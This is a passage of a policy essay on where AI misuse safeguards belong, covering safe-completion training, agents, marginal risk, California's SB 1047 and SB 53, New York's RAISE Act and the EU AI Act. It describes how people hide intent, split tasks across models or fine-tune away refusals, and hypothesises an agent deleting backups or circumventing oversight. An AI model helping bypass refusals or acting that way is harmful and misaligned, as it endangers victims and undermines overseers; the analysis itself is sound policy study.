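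Part of this disagreement is about words. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can judge safety by looking at the model alone, while O'Keefe asks whether changing the model is ever the best way to reduce harm, so both could be right. They do differ about what to try first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, but it also sets out the opposing argument that a measure taken during training or at release can reduce the risk from every later use. If a thousand companies build products on one model, its developer can add a safeguard once so that each company doesn't have to, although with open weights the safeguard lasts only until somebody removes it.

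O'Keefe's position has since gained some experimental support. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) described how OpenAI stopped training its models to guess the user's intent and then either answer or refuse. They had given o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two wordings of a technical question about setting off pyrotechnic material, both asking for exactly the same figures. It answered the neutral wording in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

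The new method scores the answer instead. One scorer rates how safe the answer is under OpenAI's policy, from 0 to 1, another rates how helpful it is on the same scale, and training rewards the product of the two:

r = h · s

The training gives no reward for a dangerous answer, however helpful, and little for a flat refusal, because it doesn't help. The model gets the most reward by helping as much as the policy allows, for example by giving general principles without quantities. In a comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained with the old method. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high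 risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 had the new training, but the two models also differed in other ways.

A developer can therefore make an unmodified model safer without knowing who is asking. But GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the pyrotechnics question was worded neutrally, and referred the user to published standards and licensed professionals. Someone who runs firework displays for a living would have to get the figures elsewhere. The method also does nothing about phishing, because it judges the answer, and the answer is an email that looks harmless by itself.

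### Agents that see the whole task

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor were considering a model that answers one request at a time. Many models now work as agents, reading files, browsing the web and running programs for hours. A criminal could ask an agent to find the employee, write the email, build the fake login page and try the stolen passwords. The agent would have most of the context that a model asked only to write the email lacks. A request to build a fake login page for somebody else's company is also rather unlike an honest user's, so the fraction in the formula for the odds is no longer close to 1.

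Agents therefore weaken the argument, at least for criminals who hand over the whole job. A criminal who wants to hide the purpose has to withhold some of the work, which makes the agent less useful. But an agent can have the context and still fail to act on it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary conversations with conversations in which the model could use tools. With tools, the models' activations still contained substantial information about whether a request was harmful, but refusals were easier to disrupt. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it.

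During long tasks, a model may also refuse too late. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents on harmful tasks with extra text added to the context. As the context grew, a larger share of the refusals came after the agent had done some of the work. For example, an agent may compile a list of phishing victims before refusing to send the emails. The paper suggests monitoring an agent's intermediate actions, which is a job for the system around the model.

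Better training also won't remove the difficulty of telling some legitimate uses from criminal ones. A security firm that tests a client's staff with fake phishing emails would give its agent the same task as a criminal would. The firm differs in having the client's permission, but the criminal can forge a letter granting it. More context gives the agent more evidence, but most of that context comes from the user.

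In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) also criticizes safety training and filters for inferring the user's circumstances from text that the user wrote. Tests can hide this weakness. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the task roughly the same and varies whether the request is benign, ambiguous or malicious. This is a good way to test whether a model responds to intent expressed in the request, but a competent criminal will send the benign version.

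Some signals are harder to fake than others. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, an essay on the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models, gives the example of a user who claims to be a nurse. The claim is weak evidence in a first message, because people tell each other which claims work. It is stronger evidence after a long history of conversations that only a nurse would be likely to have. A model that could read that history would judge the claim better than one given only a single prompt, although a patient impostor could build up a history too.

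One could go further and let the model read the user's email and files. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this would make intent easier to judge, but object that it breaks the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs. An attacker might use the model to steal everything it can read about the user. Criminals would also presumably hide their intent by connecting the model to an empty mailbox.

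Wybitul would get the context from outside the conversation. In his proposal, which nobody had yet built at full scale, a small module inside the model contains its advanced virology knowledge and switches on whenever an answer needs it. Software outside the model detects this and blocks the answer unless the user has a verified affiliation with, for example, a recognised research institution. This division of labour seems sensible, but like any identity check it needs an operator, and it can't help with phishing unless the service demands credentials for writing emails.

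### One task, several models

A criminal can also hide the context by splitting the task between models. One model summarises the employee's public posts, another writes the email and a third builds a login page "for our staff portal", so none of them receives the whole plan. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests agents on harmful tasks divided into parts that look harmless alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that dividing a task between a weak model and a strong one increased misuse, modestly for cyber questions and more for biology. Anthropic's outside testers divided work this way when they built exploits with help from both Fable 5.1 and a weaker model.

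The 2024 argument still holds almost entirely when a criminal splits a task across several models. Reviewing an account's history helps only if enough of the parts pass through that account, and if one of the models runs on the criminal's own computer, part of the record exists only there. Splitting a task takes some planning, but a model that doesn't refuse requests can help with that, even if it isn't good enough to do the difficult parts.

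The argument is weaker where one part of a task is itself dangerous. Someone or something has to supply the chemistry for a nerve agent, however the work is divided, and a model that never learned that chemistry can't supply it. Phishing has no such part, because it only requires knowing how to write a polite email.

### Defences where the attack lands

All the parts of a phishing attack come together when it reaches the victim, so Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences there: email scanners, lists of known malicious sites, browsers that warn about them, and staff trained to be careful. These work equally well against emails that people write themselves. The equivalent for biological weapons is to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, because an attacker needs both wherever the instructions come from.

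They also wanted to change red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They thought it pointless to test whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes. They wanted testers instead to build the best attack they can with the model, to give defenders early warning. They doubted that developers would do this well, because a developer can train a model not to give a bad answer but may have no fix for a model that is good at hacking, and would then be releasing it with that knowledge. They therefore recommended outside testers, and AISI's measurements of hacking ability are close to what they had in mind.

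Not everyone accepts that defences at the receiving end will be enough. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks AI has dangers that even its developers don't foresee, and that these justify government limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argued that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so limits on release gain a few months at most, and governments should use the time and money to strengthen defences. They admitted that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended and that the federal government has done little about it. This makes those few months more valuable than they acknowledge, because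 a hospital can use them to fix its software.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend their view beyond misuse, saying that the primary defence against a misaligned AI, one that acts against the intentions of its developer or user, is also downstream. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, arguing that controlling an AI from outside is not enough if its aims are wrong. The phishing argument doesn't settle this disagreement, because it depends on a user who conceals a purpose. If an agent deletes a company's backups to finish a job sooner, no user has hidden anything, and training the model better is an obvious part of the remedy.

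The protections a system needs depend on where it is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that the same humanoid robot needs different protections in a care home, where it touches frail people, and in a factory, where the main danger is to the staff who repair it. Car engineers have a procedure for assessing a part before anyone knows which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice, even for an electric motor, because the assessor has to consider every way someone might install the motor. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

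### Marginal risk

If most protection is outside the model, releasing the weights may make little difference to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor proposed judging this by marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology, given the defences already in place. Marginal risk should be counted in H, the harm that a refusal prevents. Refusing to write a phishing email prevents little harm if the criminal can easily get one elsewhere.

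With a larger group of researchers, they found in 2024 that open models posed a low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws and a substantial one in sexual images made without consent. The first finding needs revisiting, because finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and by September 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. In their May 2026 essay, they still stress that free tools have long found flaws faster than any person could and that defenders gained from them, but they have also written that AI might once again upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

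Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. If every new open model raises the number of successful attacks by 5% over the one before, each release looks minor, but ten releases raise it by 63%. An assessor who compares each model only with its predecessor would approve all ten. Also comparing the number of attacks with the number at a fixed earlier date would show the total increase.

The burden of misuse falls largely on people who never chose to use AI. Companies have to buy better email filters, and everyone has to learn to doubt realistic photographs. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers, who profit from the good uses, had a moral duty to share the burden of the bad ones. In 2024 they saw no legal way to make developers do so, other than requiring whoever hosts a model to monitor its use.

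## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they saw no legal way to make developers share the cost of misuse. California legislators were trying to create one that same year. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the state senate on 7 February. Later versions placed safety duties on anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The published text of each version shows how the drafters struggled to write one set of duties for both models that companies host and weights that anyone can download.

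### A model defined as a system

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was first called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act. The 16 April version replaced "Systems" with "Models" in the title, but the bill still defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a system. The 5 June version, which Jeremy Howard criticised, defined it as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input "how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments".

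That describes the bank's chat assistant much better than the file of weights inside it, which does nothing until somebody runs it.

*The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (Howard, 2024) reported on 19 June that the bill's definition came from AB 2885, a bill to give Californian law a single definition of artificial intelligence. The privacy committee of the State Assembly, the lower house, had told Howard this and sent him the older definitions behind AB 2885, all of which covered a system.

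*AB 2885 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, supports Howard's reading. It counts 63 bills and resolutions in one session that used the phrase "artificial intelligence", many with their own definitions. AB 2885 adapted the OECD's 2023 definition, and the analysis lists seven things an "AI system" must have or do, such as receiving inputs and influencing an environment. It describes a "model" as something that a machine-learning tool develops during training, so the model is only one part of the system. It adds that a definition need not cover an AI that "floats in a vacuum" and affects nothing around it. Weights stored on a disk would fit that description.

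Howard's history needs a small correction, because Wiener's bill, SB 1047, described models as systems before it adopted the wording that Howard read. The California Legislature's version of 8 April shows that the bill already called a model "a machine-based system" before that day's amendment added "engineered or". The new wording probably came from AB 2885, which had used the same phrase a week earlier.

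### Howard's dilemma

Howard argued that the definition would fail however a court read it. A literal reading would exclude base models, and therefore nearly all large models. If a court read it broadly enough to include them, developers would have to prove their models were safe, which would be impossible for anyone releasing weights.

On Howard's literal reading, a base model does not infer how to influence an environment, because developers train it only to predict missing words. A product built by fine-tuning the base model does influence an environment, but its own training would be too small to reach the computing threshold. He thought a court could include base models only through a "very broad and creative interpretation".

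Reading SB 1047's definition to include base models would not have taken much creativity. The definition covered outputs that "can" influence an environment, and a base model's predicted words can do so because a program can display them, send them to somebody or run them as code. The rest of the bill also makes little sense if it covered only finished systems. The developer's duties began before training. The bill defined a weight as a number inside an AI model and listed the theft of weights as a reportable incident. It classed a model combined with other software as a "derivative model", which would be odd if "model" already meant the whole combination. Wiener's purpose was plain, and courts try to avoid readings that leave a law with almost nothing to regulate.

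The legislature soon removed most of this problem. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed defining "artificial intelligence" and leaving "artificial intelligence model" undefined. The hearing was the day before Howard published his account of the definition. The legislature kept the change in the final text, which passed in August. That text still defined "artificial intelligence" as a system, but a judge would have had to give "artificial intelligence model" its ordinary or technical meaning, and either would include a base model.

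Howard's objection to the broad reading remained. "No one can ever reasonably guarantee the safety of a model", he wrote, until somebody has built it into a system. In April, his *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* had made the same point by comparing a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm. He argued that a law requiring proof of safety before release would therefore ban the release of the largest models. He wanted legislators to admit that they were choosing between control by a few large companies and wide access for good and bad users alike.

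The June version of SB 1047 called for "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". The final version required "reasonable care" and prohibited release only if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

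A developer could meet that standard without any lasting safeguard if its model was too weak to be of much help. It could find out by attacking the model itself, as OpenAI's researchers did when they trained away gpt-oss-120b's refusals and tested its biology capabilities. Howard's claim is therefore too strong for models in general, but it is much closer to the truth for a model that is dangerous without its refusals. Leaving text out of the training data might remove some biological knowledge, but no known training method stops a determined person who has the weights from using a capable model for hacking. Wiener's bill was meant for such dangerous models. The committee estimated that its threshold was about ten times the computing power used to train any model that existed in June 2024.

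### Safeguards and other people's copies

The safeguard requirements in the June version suited hosted services. A developer had to implement reasonable safeguards before the "commercial, public, or widespread use" of a model with hazardous capabilities, to prevent anyone from using those capabilities, or a derivative model, to cause critical harm. The developer also had to prevent people from using the model to create a harmful derivative, and had to re-examine its safeguards periodically, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. The operator of a hosted service could work towards meeting these requirements with filters and account reviews, but keeping users from removing safeguards was close to impossible for a developer who had published a dangerous model's weights.

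The final version dropped the phrase about removing and bypassing. It required developers to take reasonable care to implement "appropriate safeguards" before making a model available for public use, a phrase broad enough to cover both hosting a model and publishing its weights. The same duty applied before developers used the model themselves for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. It still extended to derivatives, including those the developer would never control. The developer's written safety protocol had to explain how its tests assessed the risk of later modifications, and the bill counted "removing safeguards" as a modification.

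This was a reasonable way to treat released weights, because it made developers consider other people's modifications while they could still decide not to publish. But it left much for courts to settle. Reasonable care depended partly on how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models. A company that published weights would probably look careless if those developers all hosted their models, but might look normal if several had published theirs.

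The final text also narrowed an excuse that developers of open models often use, that the same information is available elsewhere. It did not hold a developer responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources, but models covered by the bill did not count as other sources.

The drafters had more trouble with the requirement that developers be able to carry out a "full shutdown." The table shows how this requirement and the rule on fine-tuned copies changed.

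| Version (2024) | Copies the developer had to be able to shut down | Fine-tuning that moved responsibility to somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | All copies and derivatives in the possession of "a person" | No amount |
| 5 June | Those held by the original developer or a computing cluster, except under open licences | More than 25% of the original training compute |
| 18 June, committee's proposal | The model, and derivatives the developer controlled | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations |
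| August, final | Only copies and derivatives the developer controlled | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million |

In the April version, "a person" could have meant anybody, including a stranger who had downloaded the weights. Open-source developers feared they would have to build a remote off-switch into every copy, which nobody knows how to do. The June exception covered open licences that anyone could accept, meaning those that the licensor did not grant "on a discretionary basis" and that the parties did not negotiate separately. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the wording was hard to interpret and did not go far enough.

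The committee's amendments let developers put the off-switch in the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of in the model itself, and excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. The committee wrote that the open-source community "can rest easy" because downloaded models would contain no permanent kill switch.

Only the operators of large computing clusters would have had any power to shut down other people's copies. They would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut off that customer's computing resources. This would have affected a group that rented a huge cluster to modify a downloaded model, but not anyone who used their own machines or rented a few chips.

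Court orders had the same limit. The June version allowed a judge to order the deletion of a model and its weights in response to harm or an imminent threat. A developer could obey by deleting its own copies, but thousands of other people might still have the weights.

### Who answers for a modified model

Until June, the bill treated a modified model as a derivative no matter how much someone had changed it. The June version introduced the 25% rule that Wiener had announced. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that responsibility passed to anyone who changed the model using more than a quarter of the computing power its original developer had used. Below that threshold, the original developer had done most of the work and remained responsible for the result. A developer who let others fine-tune its model also had to give them enough information to work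 out whether they had exceeded the threshold.

The trouble is how little computing it takes to change a model's behaviour. Howard's example, Dolphin, took about 0.03% of the original training time. If time is a fair measure of computing power, the threshold was

25% ÷ 0.03% ≈ 830

times as high. Somebody could have repeated a modification of that size more than 800 times before the law treated the model as theirs.

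The committee questioned whether developers could meet their duty to guarantee safety up to the threshold, writing that "it is not clear that this is possible". It estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, a figure that came from a leak and might be wrong. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million in the original training.

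The bill let a new state body revise the threshold from 2027. Until then, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 30% of the training compute of a model that only just qualified, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much. Even 3% is a hundred times Dolphin's share, so the change did little for developers worried about modifications that take little computing.

There is a case for holding the original developer responsible anyway. Someone who spends $30,000 removing a model's refusals can't compensate the victims of a disaster, while a company that spent $100 million training it could at least pay some of them. The company also knows, or ought to know, that people will remove the refusals. But it can't stop them once the weights are out, so the surest way to avoid liability would have been not to publish a capable model. Lowering the threshold to 0.03%, however, would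 have let a developer publish a dangerous model with refusals that anyone could remove cheaply, and pass responsibility to the first person who did.

The final version of SB 1047 seems to have contained a drafting mistake in its list of what counted as a derivative of a covered model. The list included a fine-tuned copy if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that clause did not cover a copy fine-tuned for $30,000. The committee's June draft had no minimum cost, and the drafters probably copied the requirement from the definition of a covered model, where it made sense.

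A court could have worked around the mistake. A cheaply fine-tuned copy has still been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total, so it might count as a covered model itself, and combining it with other software would make it a derivative under another clause. But the clause as written left out the modification people most often use to remove safeguards.

### Wiener's defence and Newsom's veto

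Wiener defended the bill in an open letter that Howard quotes at length. He wrote that almost all developers of open-source models and applications would face "literally no requirements at all". The few who trained models more powerful than any then available would have to test for a handful of extremely hazardous capabilities and install reasonable safeguards if they found any. He said he had drafted this part "in a way that ensures that open source developers are able to comply".

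Wiener was right that the bill would have left almost every developer alone. The threshold excluded university projects, start-ups and anyone who built a product on somebody else's model. Howard replied that these developers depend on the few companies that can afford to train the largest models. If Meta could not publish its next model, a start-up would have no obligations under the bill but would have to rent a hosted model or download a Chinese one. Howard also expected open-source work to move out of California.

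The committee argued that the duties were modest because developers would assess risks much as national and international guidelines already recommended, and as developers said they already did, and because the bill would forbid a release only in extreme cases. Given the standard of reasonable care, this fairly describes what a company with a hosted model faced. It understates the problem for a company that wanted to publish weights, because filters and account reviews would count for little in its favour.

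Howard proposed replacing "model" with "system" throughout the bill and regulating only deployment, but the final bill did not do this. Wiener himself used the two words rather loosely, describing "guardrails around development of the largest, most powerful AI systems" in his statement to the committee. Under Howard's version, a company could have published the weights of a model it knew to be dangerous, and the duties would have fallen on whoever ran the model next. Howard accepted that his proposal would do nothing to stop people who meant harm.

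Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, reports that he was concerned about which models it covered. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of the risk of how they were deployed. He argued that it would have missed smaller models in high-risk settings and over-regulated large ones doing harmless work.

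Like Howard, Newsom wanted the law to depend on how people use AI. But Howard's proposed change would not have satisfied him, because a bill about large systems would still have left out a small model that decides which hospital patients to treat first and covered a large one that writes birthday poems. Newsom's objection also doesn't undermine the bill's main purpose. Wiener was trying to prevent disasters that only very capable models could help cause, and in 2024 training compute was a rough but workable sign of capability. California could have passed a separate law on hospital software as well.

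Newsom signed AB 2885, which took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. The law gives California a general definition of "artificial intelligence" that describes a system.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law is narrower than earlier proposals, which would have required outside audits and a "kill switch" for some AI.

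The act applies to "frontier models", which Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarizes as models trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, but a hobbyist who fine-tunes a huge model doesn't become a regulated developer, because the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power themselves. The act does not include the 25% rule or its successors.

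SB 53 also brought back the definition that Howard had criticized, using AB 2885's wording to define an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system. This does little harm, because who has duties under the law depends on the terms "frontier model", which is defined by training, and "deploy".

SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software. Giving a third party the weights is therefore deployment, even if the company never runs a service. The drafters evidently had open-weight releases in mind, since people can fully modify and copy a model only if they have its weights. Howard's definitions, which treat release and deployment as separate acts, do not fit this law. Using a model only internally does not count as deployment, nor does giving it to someone, such as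 an outside tester, mainly to develop or evaluate it.

The act partly covers internal use. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2025) reports that the framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. These developers must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model.

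The act defines catastrophic risk much as SB 1047 defined critical harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes it as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

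None of these provisions requires a particular safeguard. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to install safeguards and would have forbidden some releases, whereas SB 53 mainly makes them disclose what they do. SB 53 goes a little further than disclosure because a large developer must "write, implement" and publish its framework (California Legislature, *SB 53*). The company decides what to promise in the framework, but it must keep those promises, such as a commitment not to publish weights until outside testers have tried to remove the model's refusals.

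Disclosure suits released weights better than most other duties, because a developer can complete the report before publication and needs no control over the copies afterwards. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a legislative analysis. This duty suits released weights less well, because the operator of a hosted model may find an incident in its records, while the developer of an open-weight model may learn of one from the news or never learn of it.

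Suppose a large company finds that its new model can build complete exploits once somebody removes its refusals. Under the final version of SB 1047, the company would have had to decide whether publishing the weights posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, and a court could later have disagreed. Under SB 53, it can publish the weights as long as it has reported what the act requires, told the truth and followed its own framework. Anyone harmed by the exploits might still sue under ordinary tort law.

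### New York's RAISE Act

When Newsom signed SB 53, New York was still considering its own law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, but the governor had not yet signed it.

The version legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It required large developers to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying a frontier model, and it prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its definition of "deploy" included making a model available for others to modify and copy, so it would have applied to published weights.

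Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The agreed version mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it appears to leave out the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees developers. Under the amendments, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's.

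## How European and Chinese law divide duties between models, systems and services

California's legislature and many others took their general definition of artificial intelligence from the OECD. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and traced most of the official definitions to a few sources, mainly the OECD's 2019 papers and the textbook they drew on, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

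### How the OECD's "model" changed its meaning

In their textbook, Russell and Norvig describe an agent as something that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Some agents contain a model, by which they mean knowledge of how the world works. In a self-driving car, the model would predict that a cyclist who has disappeared behind a lorry will come out on the other side, and another part of the car would decide when to brake.

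In 2019 the OECD redefined the agent as an "AI system" made of sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" that connects them. A model was still a representation of the surroundings, but the OECD now included one in every system. In 2022 it simplified the scheme and replaced "operational logic" with "AI model" in its diagram, though the written definition still described a representation of the environment. By 2024 the OECD was calling a model a "core component" that a system uses to make inferences. Sun and colleagues found four other accounts of the word in the same document. One covers the rule by which a program chooses its actions, so "model" could now refer to the part of a car that decides when to brake, as well as to its predictions about the cyclist.

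The wider meaning suits language models, which perform tasks themselves and are not obviously models of anything. But it is awkward for lawyers, because the meaning of "AI model" changed while "AI system" kept roughly the same one. The OECD acknowledged in 2024 that people interpret "model" differently, and said that its definition of a system deliberately left liability aside. That was reasonable for a body that writes recommendations, but the European Union was attaching binding duties to the same words. The EU's first draft adapted the OECD's 2019 text, the OECD then revised its definition with the EU's negotiations in mind, and the final EU law moved closer to that revision.

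### The AI Act's two tracks

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt after deployment, and it must infer from its input how to produce predictions, decisions or other results that can affect the physical or digital world. In *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, Villalobos-Quesada examined the seven elements that the European Commission finds in this definition and concluded that most exclude very little. Inference is the main element that distinguishes AI from ordinary software.

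The Commission's 2021 draft regulated only systems, and sorted them by intended purpose. This worked for a program that ranks job applicants, but it worked badly for ChatGPT, which people use for almost anything and which appeared in November 2022, during negotiations over the draft. The Council, which represents national governments, proposed extra duties for "general purpose AI systems", while the European Parliament proposed duties for the "foundation model" underneath. The final Act combined the two terms into "general-purpose AI model".

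Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act describes a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its developer puts it on the market. The Act does not define "AI model" on its own. The closest equivalent is in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. A model alone is also not a system under the component test that Sun and colleagues drew up.

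The Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as summarised in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A bank that runs a chat assistant mainly has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If it connects the same model to software that decides who gets a loan, it has a high-risk system, because the Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The provider of that system must manage its risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Both products use the same weights, and the model's developer has its own duties in either case.

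Those duties begin when the developer places the model on the EU market. Recital 97 lists direct downloads, physical copies and APIs as ways of doing this. OpenAI therefore places a model on the market both when it publishes weights and when it sells access to a model that stays on its own computers, so Howard's distinction between release and deployment doesn't affect whether a developer has duties. The recital exempts purely internal use that isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights, unless the model has "systemic risk".

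### What the developer of an open-weight model owes

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a language model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes the weights. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a language model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, so this one qualifies. Article 53 would normally require the company to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

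The first two duties do not apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on using the model. Letting people download the file is not enough. Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or if, like Meta's Llama licences, it requires companies with very many users to ask for separate permission. A developer that charges for the model also loses the exemption.

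| Duty | Hosted model | Model under an open-source licence | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluating and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

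The exemption makes sense as a way to avoid duplication, because anyone with the weights and architecture can learn much of what the documentation would contain by examining and testing the model. They can't read the training text from the weights, so the law still requires the copyright policy and the summary.

Suppose the company then trains a successor with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has "high-impact capabilities" and hence systemic risk. Systemic risk roughly means a risk of large-scale harm that can spread across the EU. The company may argue that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, the company loses the open-source exemption and takes on the duties in the last row of the table.

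The exemption ends there because being able to inspect a dangerous model does not make it safe. The legislators also recognised that compliance may be harder to secure after an open-source release, so Recital 112 describes early notice of a very large model as especially important when the developer plans such a release.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

A group in Berlin downloads the Lyon company's first model, trains away its refusals and publishes the result. Under Recital 97, fine-tuning can produce a new model. Whoever places a new general-purpose model on the market is its provider. The July 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as a provider if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A modifier who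 exceeds the threshold has a provider's duties only for the modification, such as documenting the data it added.

The Commission's threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the Lyon model. If the Berlin group used the same share as Dolphin, 0.03%, it would need about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, so the threshold is roughly 1,100 times too high to cover the group. The 25% threshold in the June 2024 version of SB 1047 had the same weakness. The Commission recognised that few modifications would reach its threshold at the time. Its guidelines are not binding law, so a court could set a different threshold.

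Sun and colleagues describe two academic alternatives to a computing threshold. Pacchiardi and others would assess how far the model's behaviour has changed. Hacker and Holweg would sort modifications by type, treating a system prompt or minor fine-tuning as insubstantial and jailbreaking as substantial. Either would be more likely than a computing threshold to make the Berlin group a provider. Sun and colleagues object that people would still have to argue about what "substantial" means, and that neither proposal first establishes what the model is. Making the group a provider also helps only if the authorities can find it, and people can publish modified weights anonymously.

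Companies that build systems can't rely on the one-third rule. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a firm takes on a system provider's duties if it sells another company's system under its own name, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A bank could therefore take on these duties for a loan-scoring system without changing the model's weights.

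### Safeguards once the weights are public

The Act requires the Lyon company to reduce the systemic risks of its larger model but doesn't specify how. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show some other way that it complies with the Act.

Measure 5.1 of the Code lists possible safeguards, including input and output filters, staged access through an API, and tools for other companies to use. Sun and colleagues point out that these are parts of a system. The EU thus accepts that a developer can fulfil a duty about a model by putting safeguards around it, which is sensible for hosted models.

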